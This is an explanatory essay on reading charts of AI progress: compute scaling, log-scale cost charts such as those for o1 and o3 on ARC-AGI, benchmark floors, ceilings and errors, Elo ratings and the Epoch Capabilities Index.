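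| Training compute | Years at fivefold growth | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 50 |
| 8,100 | 5.6 | 25 |
| 729,000 | 8.4 | 12.5 |

On a log chart of compute, the last model is almost six orders of magnitude above the first, and it makes an eighth as many errors. That reduction in errors could be modest or enormous, depending on how serious the consequences of a failure are, but readers can't infer it from the height of the compute line.

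Efficiency gains shorten the time a halving takes, because C in the formula is effective compute. If methods and data improve tenfold a year on top of the growth in raw compute, as Ho guesses, a halving takes about 14 months. It takes just under two years at the low end of Ho's range and about ten months at the high end.

For simplicity, the derivation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and that one wrong token ruins the task, although a model can often correct its mistakes. It also relies on a scaling law for *pre-training*, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now gain a lot from *post-training*, the later phase in which they train the model to follow instructions and work through problems. The 90-fold figure is best taken as a rough guide to what extra compute achieves when nothing else changes.

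### Charts that mark human levels on a compute axis

Some charts of computing power carry labels that turn the axis into a scale of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made some of the best known. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and in later books, he plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy from 1900 to 2100, using a log vertical axis. Labels marked the levels of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains combined.

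Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, and the capacity of the whole human race by about 2049.

Kurzweil agreed that a machine with as much computing power as a human brain can do nothing without the right software. He treated hardware as necessary but not sufficient, and gave a separate, later date of 2029 for machines with human-level intelligence. He therefore didn't confuse computing power with capability, but readers who look only at the chart will see the words "human brain" and miss the qualification, which is in the text.

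Exponential growth makes up fairly quickly for large errors in estimates of the brain's capacity. At the current improvement of 49% a year in performance per dollar, the line would cross the brain's capacity about eleven and a half years later if the true figure were 100 times higher. A bigger weakness of using such a chart to follow AI is that it shows only the price of calculation and leaves out the rise in spending, which has driven most of the growth in training compute.

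Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, compared models with people more directly in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. His chart plots effective compute on a log vertical axis and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. He expected effective compute to grow about another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and therefore expected another jump in capability as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

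The straight line in Aschenbrenner's chart shows effective compute. He placed the school stages by comparing what each model could do with what would be impressive in a child of that age. The amount of compute doesn't determine how far apart the stages should be, or what comes after "high schooler". By Fogelson and colleagues' formula, 100,000 times the effective compute would cut the failure rate to about a sixth on tasks a model can mostly do already, but no rule converts that reduction into years of school.

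In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected to putting people and models on one axis, because a single point hides the difference between what a model does well and what it does badly. GPT-4 could do things that few teenagers can, such as write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but it also invented court cases and failed at arithmetic with long numbers.

Several of Kannegieter's examples are out of date. Kannegieter cited a top score of 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%, but GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on a later benchmark in the same series. The objection to the axis doesn't depend on those examples, though. Even in late 2026, the models with the highest ECI scores fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

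Aschenbrenner had already conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" and that GPT-4's abilities were uneven. He thought most of the gaps came from fixable limits on how people used the models, such as a lack of tools, and that the models already had most of the underlying intelligence. A broader defence of such charts is that unevenness matters less over a long enough period. If AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within a few years, a single line shows the main change well enough.

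This is a reasonable defence of the line's direction, but it doesn't help much with dates, which are what people usually want from the chart. AI will pass people at different tasks in different years, so someone who wants to know when models will be able to do a particular job needs evidence about that job.

Aschenbrenner's own evidence also shows that performance follows compute only loosely. He points out that the best score on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, rose from about 50% in mid-2022 to over 90% by mid-2024. By the formula e^(−LT), going from 50% to 90% would take about 200,000 times as much compute, or more than seven years at fivefold annual growth, but it took two years. Much of the gain must have come from better methods, better data and the improvements that Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step, and he left unhobbling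 off the chart. He was right to expect fast progress, but a forecast based on compute alone would have predicted much slower progress.

### The case for compute as an indicator

Compute has practical advantages over test scores because it has no maximum and means the same thing in every period. In Epoch AI's data, the figures run from 3.5×10¹⁴ calculations for a small vision model in 2010 to 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4, more than a trillion times as many. No benchmark could usefully rank both models. However, the compute figures are often estimates, because many developers don't publish them.

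Compute also correlates with broad measures of performance. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute should add about the same number of points.

The number of points per tenfold step in compute isn't fixed, though. The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. For non-reasoning models, Epoch AI finds a rise of only 6 points a year. Compute at the frontier grows by 0.7 tenfold steps a year, so these rates work out to about 20 and 9 points per step. The comparison is rough, because the best models haven't always been the ones with the most compute, but it suggests that a change of method can double the apparent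 gain from each step.

Time horizons have also risen along with compute, but that alone proves little, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will form a straight line when plotted against each other on log axes, whether or not one causes the other.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried a better test by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer had trained several sizes with nearly the same methods, so differences between small and large models in a family should come mostly from compute. On log axes, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon across 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for Meta having trained the larger Llama models on no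 more text than the smaller ones.

This is decent evidence that time horizon follows a power law in compute when methods stay fixed. But the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, and the lines began to level off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive.

If this relationship between compute and capability holds, slower growth in compute would slow progress in proportion. Whitfill and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. A model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend from 2019 to 2025 continued. For an 80% chance of success, the delay is seven years. Their calculation assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can add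 compute for experiments. If AI systems could speed up research on algorithms without more compute, the delays would be shorter.

A slowdown in the growth of frontier training compute is plausible, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so the top developers can outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on global chip production within a few years.

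### What a compute chart misses

GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3×10²³ calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about 5×10²³. On a log chart of training compute since 2010, the two models would appear at almost the same height, but Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge.

A better model can even appear lower on a chart of training compute than the one it replaces. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. New post-training techniques made this possible. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could match that model's overall performance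 after only $20 million of pre-training.

OpenAI seems to have been disappointed by GPT-4.5. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

The drop in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 also depends on what the chart counts. Training compute normally covers only the final training run, but Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, including training, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A chart of all the compute behind each model would probably show GPT-5 above GPT-4.5.

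Training compute also leaves out inference compute, which matters more now that reasoning models can improve an answer by working on it for longer. The same trained model can perform at several levels depending on how much inference compute the user pays for, but a chart of training compute shows it as a single point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers devote to research and inference as well as training.

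Counting the chips used for inference wouldn't solve the problem, because efficiency improves there too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Someone who tracked only the chips' computing capacity would have missed the remaining gain of nearly 1.8-fold.

Compute is useful for predicting ability before there is a model to test. After that, it adds little to what tests can reveal. A failed training run can use as many calculations as a successful one, and both would have the same height on the chart.

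## What does a straight line mean when the cost axis is logarithmic?

Reasoning models do better with more inference compute, so developers now publish charts that plot score against cost, usually with cost on a log scale. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord named these *log-x charts* in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, and argued that many people were misreading them.

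A log vertical axis makes exponential growth look modest. Ord's example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The count rose from thousands to tens of billions in about fifty years, but it appears as a straight line on such an axis. A log horizontal axis does the opposite, making sharply shrinking returns look like steady progress. A straight line there means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor.

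If every extra unit of spending brought the same gain, the line would curve upwards. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* gives the example of a model whose accuracy is 25 + 0.3X, where X is its size. Accuracy is 25.3% at a size of 1, 28% at 10 and 55% at 100. On a log axis, accuracy appears almost flat at first and then appears to rise suddenly, although every unit of size adds the same 0.3 percentage points.

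### OpenAI's chart for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, includes two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest US high-school students. One plots accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. The caption describes performance as improving "smoothly" with both kinds of compute. Neither compute axis has numbers, so readers can't tell whether the most accurate answers cost cents or thousands of dollars.

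Readers can still estimate ratios of compute. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, accuracy in the training chart rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much compute for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises on problems and gets feedback on its solutions. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much, or ten times as much for every 15 points. Ord also found that a 100-fold increase in inference compute typically achieves as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

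OpenAI also reports that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring system ranked 1,000 answers and picked the best. Reaching 93% took roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute as reaching 74%.

### What trying again can achieve

Ord describes exponentially rising costs as typical of brute force, which means repeating a basic approach until it works. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this by letting models attempt each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. One model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software issues, with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%.

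The share of problems solved often rose in a nearly straight line when the x-axis was logarithmic. Ord notes that the lines typically looked straight from about 20% to 80%. Over a wider range, they were S-curves.

A made-up example shows where the straight part comes from. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a benchmark has four groups of problems of equal size, with p at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

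| Attempts per problem | Share solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

Beyond 10 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 23 to 25 points, because it lets the model solve roughly one more group of problems. The line is almost straight even though the model does not improve.

The slope depends on the benchmark as well as the model. If a model had a 1% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, it would solve about 10% of the problems with 10 attempts at each, 63% with 100, and nearly all of them with 1,000. A steep line may therefore mean only that the problems are about equally hard, and slopes from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

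Ord concluded that OpenAI's chart couldn't show whether o1 was doing better than brute force, but guessed that it was, because o1 had taken so long to develop. Another reason to think so is that the chart gives o1's accuracy for a single answer, with no checker to pick out the right one from many. Repeated sampling helps most where software can check the answers automatically, as with computer code and formal proofs, so o1's line would be more impressive even if it were identical to the line for repeated sampling.

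### o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, three months after o1. Much of the excitement was about o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for most people. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested a preview version of o3. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The released versions of o1 had scored between 25% and 32%.

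On the log-x chart of these results, o3's dots are far above o1's but also far to the right. Toby Ord pointed out that o3's low setting used more than 10 times the inference compute of o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than 1,000 times as much. The high setting cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord compared the text o3 wrote for one puzzle to the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica.

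The chart had no results for o1 and o3 at the same cost, so it couldn't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget. A rough calculation suggests the budget could matter a lot. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, estimated that scores rise by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost. At that rate, o1 would have gone from 25% to 70% with 1,000 times the compute, about 18 points below o3's score. But o1 might have levelled off well below 70%, in which case the better model would account for much more of the gain. Settling this would have required testing o1 with the larger budget.

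Some of the gain may also have come from practice on similar puzzles, since OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set.

ARC Prize's figures show that the two o3 settings differed mainly in the number of attempts. Both used about 56,000 tokens per attempt. Making about 170 times as many attempts added the last 12 points, a gain of only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

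ARC Prize nevertheless denied that o3's scores were just brute force. It called the model a genuine breakthrough and argued that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same level. The argument is strong for GPT-4, which had scored close to zero, but it doesn't show that o3 improved on o1, which was already a reasoning model. Ord also thought o3 probably did better than o1 for its cost, but considered the public data only weak evidence.

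Even the cost of the high setting was uncertain, because OpenAI hadn't yet set a price for o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that ARC Prize later raised its estimate from about $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000, based on the prices of o1-pro, an expensive model. ARC Prize has since lowered the figure to $4,560, based on o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The number of tokens the model had used never changed, but at $30,000 its dot would have moved one tenfold step to the right.

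The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less inference compute available and no direct training on the puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At its high setting, it returned answers to 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%.

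### What real improvement would look like

Ord asked developers to test old and new models over overlapping ranges of cost, and ideally to plot brute-force and human results on the same chart. Readers could then see whether the new model's line was further left, steeper or higher at its plateau.

Suppose a model scores 20% at $1 a task and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase in cost, so that it reaches 80% at $10,000. If a new model is ten times cheaper at every score, the whole line moves left and 80% costs $1,000. If the new model instead also scores 20% at $1 but gains 30 points per tenfold increase, 80% costs $100. A higher plateau matters most when more spending no longer improves the old model's score. If that score levelled off at 40%, no budget would raise it to 80%.

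Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher plateau much better evidence of progress than a shift to the left. A shift to the left divides costs by a constant, which computer scientists don't usually regard as a great advance when costs grow exponentially. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that can't affect its decision, does better because it halves the exponent. A search that needed 10⁸ steps would then need about 10⁴, and the slope on a log-x chart would double. Ord's other example is a METR chart of performance on machine-learning research tasks, in which human experts gained more from extra time than the AI models of 2024 did.

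This ranking makes sense for a single improvement, but cost cuts can compound. If developers make models ten times cheaper every year, a score that costs $10,000 a task today will cost $10 a task in three years, even if the slope never changes. Someone who wants to use the model will mostly care about that price.

### Steady progress from diminishing returns

Diminishing returns to compute don't have to slow progress over time if compute grows exponentially. If a score follows S = a + b·log₁₀C and compute follows C = C₀·gᵗ, then

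S = a + b·log₁₀C₀ + (b·log₁₀g)·t

If a score rises b points for each tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the score rises by the same b·log₁₀g points every year until it nears its ceiling. With b = 15 and g = 4, that is about 9 points a year.

A straight line means steady yearly gains only if compute keeps growing at the same rate. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned that compute for reasoning training couldn't keep growing as fast as it did between o1 and o3. Once reasoning training takes up a large share of all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time, and progress in reasoning models may slow as a result. In the example above, going from tenfold to fourfold growth would cut the yearly gain from 15 points to 9.

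Another reply is that test scores are a poor measure of what customers get for their money. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a participant raised OpenAI's argument that better models lead to better products, more users and more revenue, which pays for more compute. As the participant understood it, costs may rise exponentially, but so may the value. Ord accepts that financial returns could grow quickly even when test scores don't. A log-x chart can't settle this question, because it doesn't show what a higher score is worth.

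### How quickly the cost of matching o3 fell

In January 2025, Ord also estimated how long it would take AI to beat o3's 88% at human-level cost, a forecast that can be checked against later results. Epoch AI's estimates at the time implied that the cost of a given level of performance fell about fourfold a year, roughly threefold from better algorithms and 1.4-fold from cheaper computing. At that rate, a 1,000-fold reduction takes five years. Allowing for uncertainty, Ord's best guess was less than six years.

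The table compares the o3 preview with later models that Vahdati and colleagues list in their survey, which covers results up to February 2026.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
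| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat o3's best score for less than Ord's $3 about 13 months after the forecast. The forecast of "less than six years" was therefore correct but far too cautious. By ARC Prize's current estimate of o3's cost, the cost had fallen about 2,400-fold, while a fourfold yearly decline would have reduced it only about fivefold.

The answer depends on how much it costs to pay a person to solve a puzzle. ARC Prize said it paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, but Vahdati and colleagues estimate $0.30 to $0.60, based on one to two minutes of work at a median wage. None of the models in the table scores above 88% for $0.60 or less a puzzle.

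Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall in cost from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro to fewer parallel attempts rather than to fundamentally more efficient reasoning. The 1,024-attempt setting was certainly an extravagant starting point, but fewer attempts can't be the whole explanation, because o3 scored only 75.7% with 6 attempts. GPT-5.2 Pro is also better at the puzzles, since it doesn't need a thousand attempts to reach 90%.

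The cheaper o3 setting is a fairer starting point. Gemini 3 Flash scored nine points higher at about a 150th of the cost. Going from six attempts to one would cut the cost by a factor of six at most, so the remaining factor of about 25 must have come from elsewhere, such as cheaper tokens, shorter answers or a better model. Training on similar puzzles may also have contributed, but developers don't disclose what data they use, as Vahdati and colleagues point out. If it did contribute, the cost of other kinds of reasoning may not have fallen as fast.

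Results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzles, come closer to the comparison Ord wanted. In April 2025, the released o3 scored 2.9% at $2.52 a puzzle. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% at $3.64. By the survey's estimate of 15 points per tenfold increase in spending, the higher cost would account for only two or three points of the 66-point gain.

### Score and cost on today's leaderboards

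ARC Prize now plots score against cost per task and draws a line through each model's results at different reasoning levels. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically level off as thinking time increases. Readers can compare two models wherever their cost ranges overlap and see where further spending stops helping.

In June 2025, Ord welcomed ARC Prize's charts as exactly the kind the essay had asked for. They showed substantial progress at OpenAI, mostly as a shift of the curve to the left, with the same performance costing about 50 times less than with the first o1 preview. The cost ranges were still too narrow to tell whether the slope or the plateau had changed.

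The leaderboard includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Testing o3 with 1,024 attempts on 100 puzzles cost $456,000 by ARC Prize's current estimate, so a similar run today wouldn't appear. The limit excludes results few people could afford to reproduce, but it also prevents the chart from showing the most a model could achieve with an unlimited budget.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outside developers submit their own systems, also lists costs. One entry from July 2026, Tycho, scored 100% on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $2,986. Research papers report both figures less often. Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 80 papers and found that only 9 gave a cost as well as a score.

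## How much capability do benchmark scores, ratings and combined indexes measure?

A chart of AI performance usually has a benchmark score, a rating or a combined index on its vertical axis. These measures rank models fairly well but are much worse at showing how far apart the models are, which a reader needs to know to judge whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### Floors and ceilings

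A benchmark can only separate models whose ability falls within its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a much easier benchmark. Researchers call these floor and ceiling effects, and call a benchmark *saturated* once the best models are close to its ceiling.

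The floor isn't always 0%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will get about 25%.

Top scores on FrontierMath rose from near zero to near 100% in under two years. When Epoch AI released the first three tiers of problems in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of them. It added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the top score was about 5%. Epoch AI had written that some of these problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before.

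By then Epoch AI had a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, which consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were still unsolved in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Astra solved two, or 3%, in the same month that it scored near the maximum on another mathematics benchmark. Someone who saw only one of these scores might think that AI had almost finished with mathematics or had barely started, depending on which score they saw.

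Mistakes in a benchmark can also lower the highest achievable score, because the scoring program may reject correct answers. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems contained errors, and repeated that figure in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. After OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch AI used two AI models to look for suspect problems and had mathematicians check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the resulting update, in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. If all 19 flaws had caused the program to reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version of Tier 4, though some of the flaws were probably milder.

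This makes it risky to draw one line through scores from before and after the update. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4. Later models scored over 80% on the corrected version. They were surely better at mathematics, but some of the rise may have come from the corrections.

Scores can also be too high if a model has seen the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, including 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems on which Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. Cheating would produce the opposite difference, and Epoch AI didn't find this one statistically significant.

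### Equal gains in score

Astra's predecessors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also did well on the corrected Tier 4, scoring 83.0% and 90.2% respectively, according to henry. Each of the two steps up to Astra's 97.6% is therefore a little over seven points. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 problems private, and seven points on a set of that size is three problems.

These scores are good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at problems of this kind, but they don't show whether ability improved as much from Sol to Fable 5 as from Fable 5 to Astra. The last three problems may have needed much more mathematical ability than the three before them, or only one technique that Fable 5 lacked.

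The same difficulty arises with bigger jumps. A model that gains 20 points on Tiers 1–3 has solved about 59 more of the 295 problems. It may have become better at mathematics generally, or it may have learned a single skill that dozens of similar problems require. The only way to find out is to look at which problems it solved. Nobody chose the problems to represent equal shares of a mathematician's job, so solving half of them doesn't mean a model is halfway to doing that job.

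A correct answer may not require the ability that the problem's author meant to test. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that AI models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. A scoring program that checks only the final answer gives a correct answer the same mark whichever method produced it.

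Even the ranking of models can depend on the mix of problems. If one model does better on Tiers 1–3 and another on Tier 4, which one scores higher overall depends on how many problems of each kind the benchmark includes.

The mix of question difficulties also determines the shape of a chart over time. Suppose problems come in ten levels of difficulty, and each year's model masters one more level than the last. On a benchmark with ten questions at each level, the score rises by ten points a year. If the benchmark instead has 64 questions at level 6 and four at each of the other levels, the score rises by four points a year to 20% in year five, jumps to 84% in year six, and then rises by four points a year again. The models improve by one level a year in both cases, but a reader of the second chart would conclude that there was a breakthrough in year six.

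*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in how much the difficulty of a benchmark's questions should vary. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to small differences between models near that level, but useless elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely makes the benchmark useful over a wider range, but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. More questions help in both cases. Designers also have a reason to concentrate on problems that the current best models only just fail, because those problems will distinguish the next few models. Scores on such a benchmark are likely to rise steeply soon after its release, whatever happens to the pace of progress.

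### Elo ratings

Ratings have no fixed maximum because they depend on how models do against each other. The best-known rating system is the one the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. To rate AI models in the same way, judges pick the better of two models' work on the same task. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses.

The gap between two ratings gives the probability that one model beats the other:

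P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and A's probability of winning is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1.

| Gap in rating | Odds of winning | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

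Leads at the top of a leaderboard are often much smaller than these. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes with 1,271 points, 67 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). By the formula, Fable 5.2 should win about 60% of their contests. The 95% confidence intervals run from 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and from 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet 5.5, so the gap could be as small as 14 points or as large as 121, which correspond to win rates of about 52% and 67%.

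Behind the Elo formula is an older statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, that gives each competitor a *strength*. Strength is 10^(R/400), and the formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the strengths. The odds that A wins are simply s_A divided by s_B. Unlike an Elo rating, Bradley-Terry strength has a true zero, which belongs to a competitor that always loses to everyone. Doubling a model's strength doubles its odds against every opponent and adds about 120 points to its rating. Strength is therefore on a ratio scale, and "twice as strong" has an exact meaning. The Elo rating is its logarithm, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of the predictions.

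The model assumes that one number is enough to describe each competitor. If A is favoured 10 to 1 over B, and B is favoured 10 to 1 over C, then A should be favoured 100 to 1 over C. Real preferences can break this rule. For instance, judges might prefer A to B for its colours, B to C for its layout, and C to A for its speed.

Even when the assumption holds, strength measures the odds of winning, which may be quite different from ability at the task. Suppose careful judges prefer one model's work to another's ten times out of eleven, a gap of 400 points. If half the judges start choosing at random, the better model will win only about 70% of the time, and the gap will shrink to about 150 points even though neither model has changed. Similarly, the stronger player wins more reliably at tennis than at poker, where luck plays a bigger part.

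This matters less for chess, where being good mostly means beating people, than for programming. A model that wins 99.9% of coding contests against a rival has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but few people would call it 1,000 times better at programming. A customer who needs a program cares whether it works, not how often it would have beaten another model's.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

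A benchmark score can also be turned into odds by treating every question as an opponent. A model that gets 60% right has odds of 1.5 to 1 against a typical question, and one that gets 40% right has odds of 1 to 1.5, so the first model's odds are 2.25 times the second's. Educational researchers developed *item response theory* (IRT) to compare students who had sat different exams. It builds on this idea by using the answers to estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

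The ECI does something similar for AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

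The formula turns scores into distances. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for example, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(−1) is 0.27. A model that scores 88% is two units above it, because σ(2) is 0.88. The two models are therefore three units apart.

The same scores imply different distances if the slopes are different. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale.

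| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A 20-point gain on WeirdML thus indicates a much bigger improvement than a 20-point gain on ARC-AGI. Someone comparing the two lines on an ordinary chart of scores would probably think the opposite, because the ARC-AGI line would rise faster.

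Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the combination that best fits all the scores it has. This is possible because many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks. If two models did equally well on one benchmark and only one of them has been tested on a harder one, that result still helps to estimate the other model's capability. The original version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information about capability.

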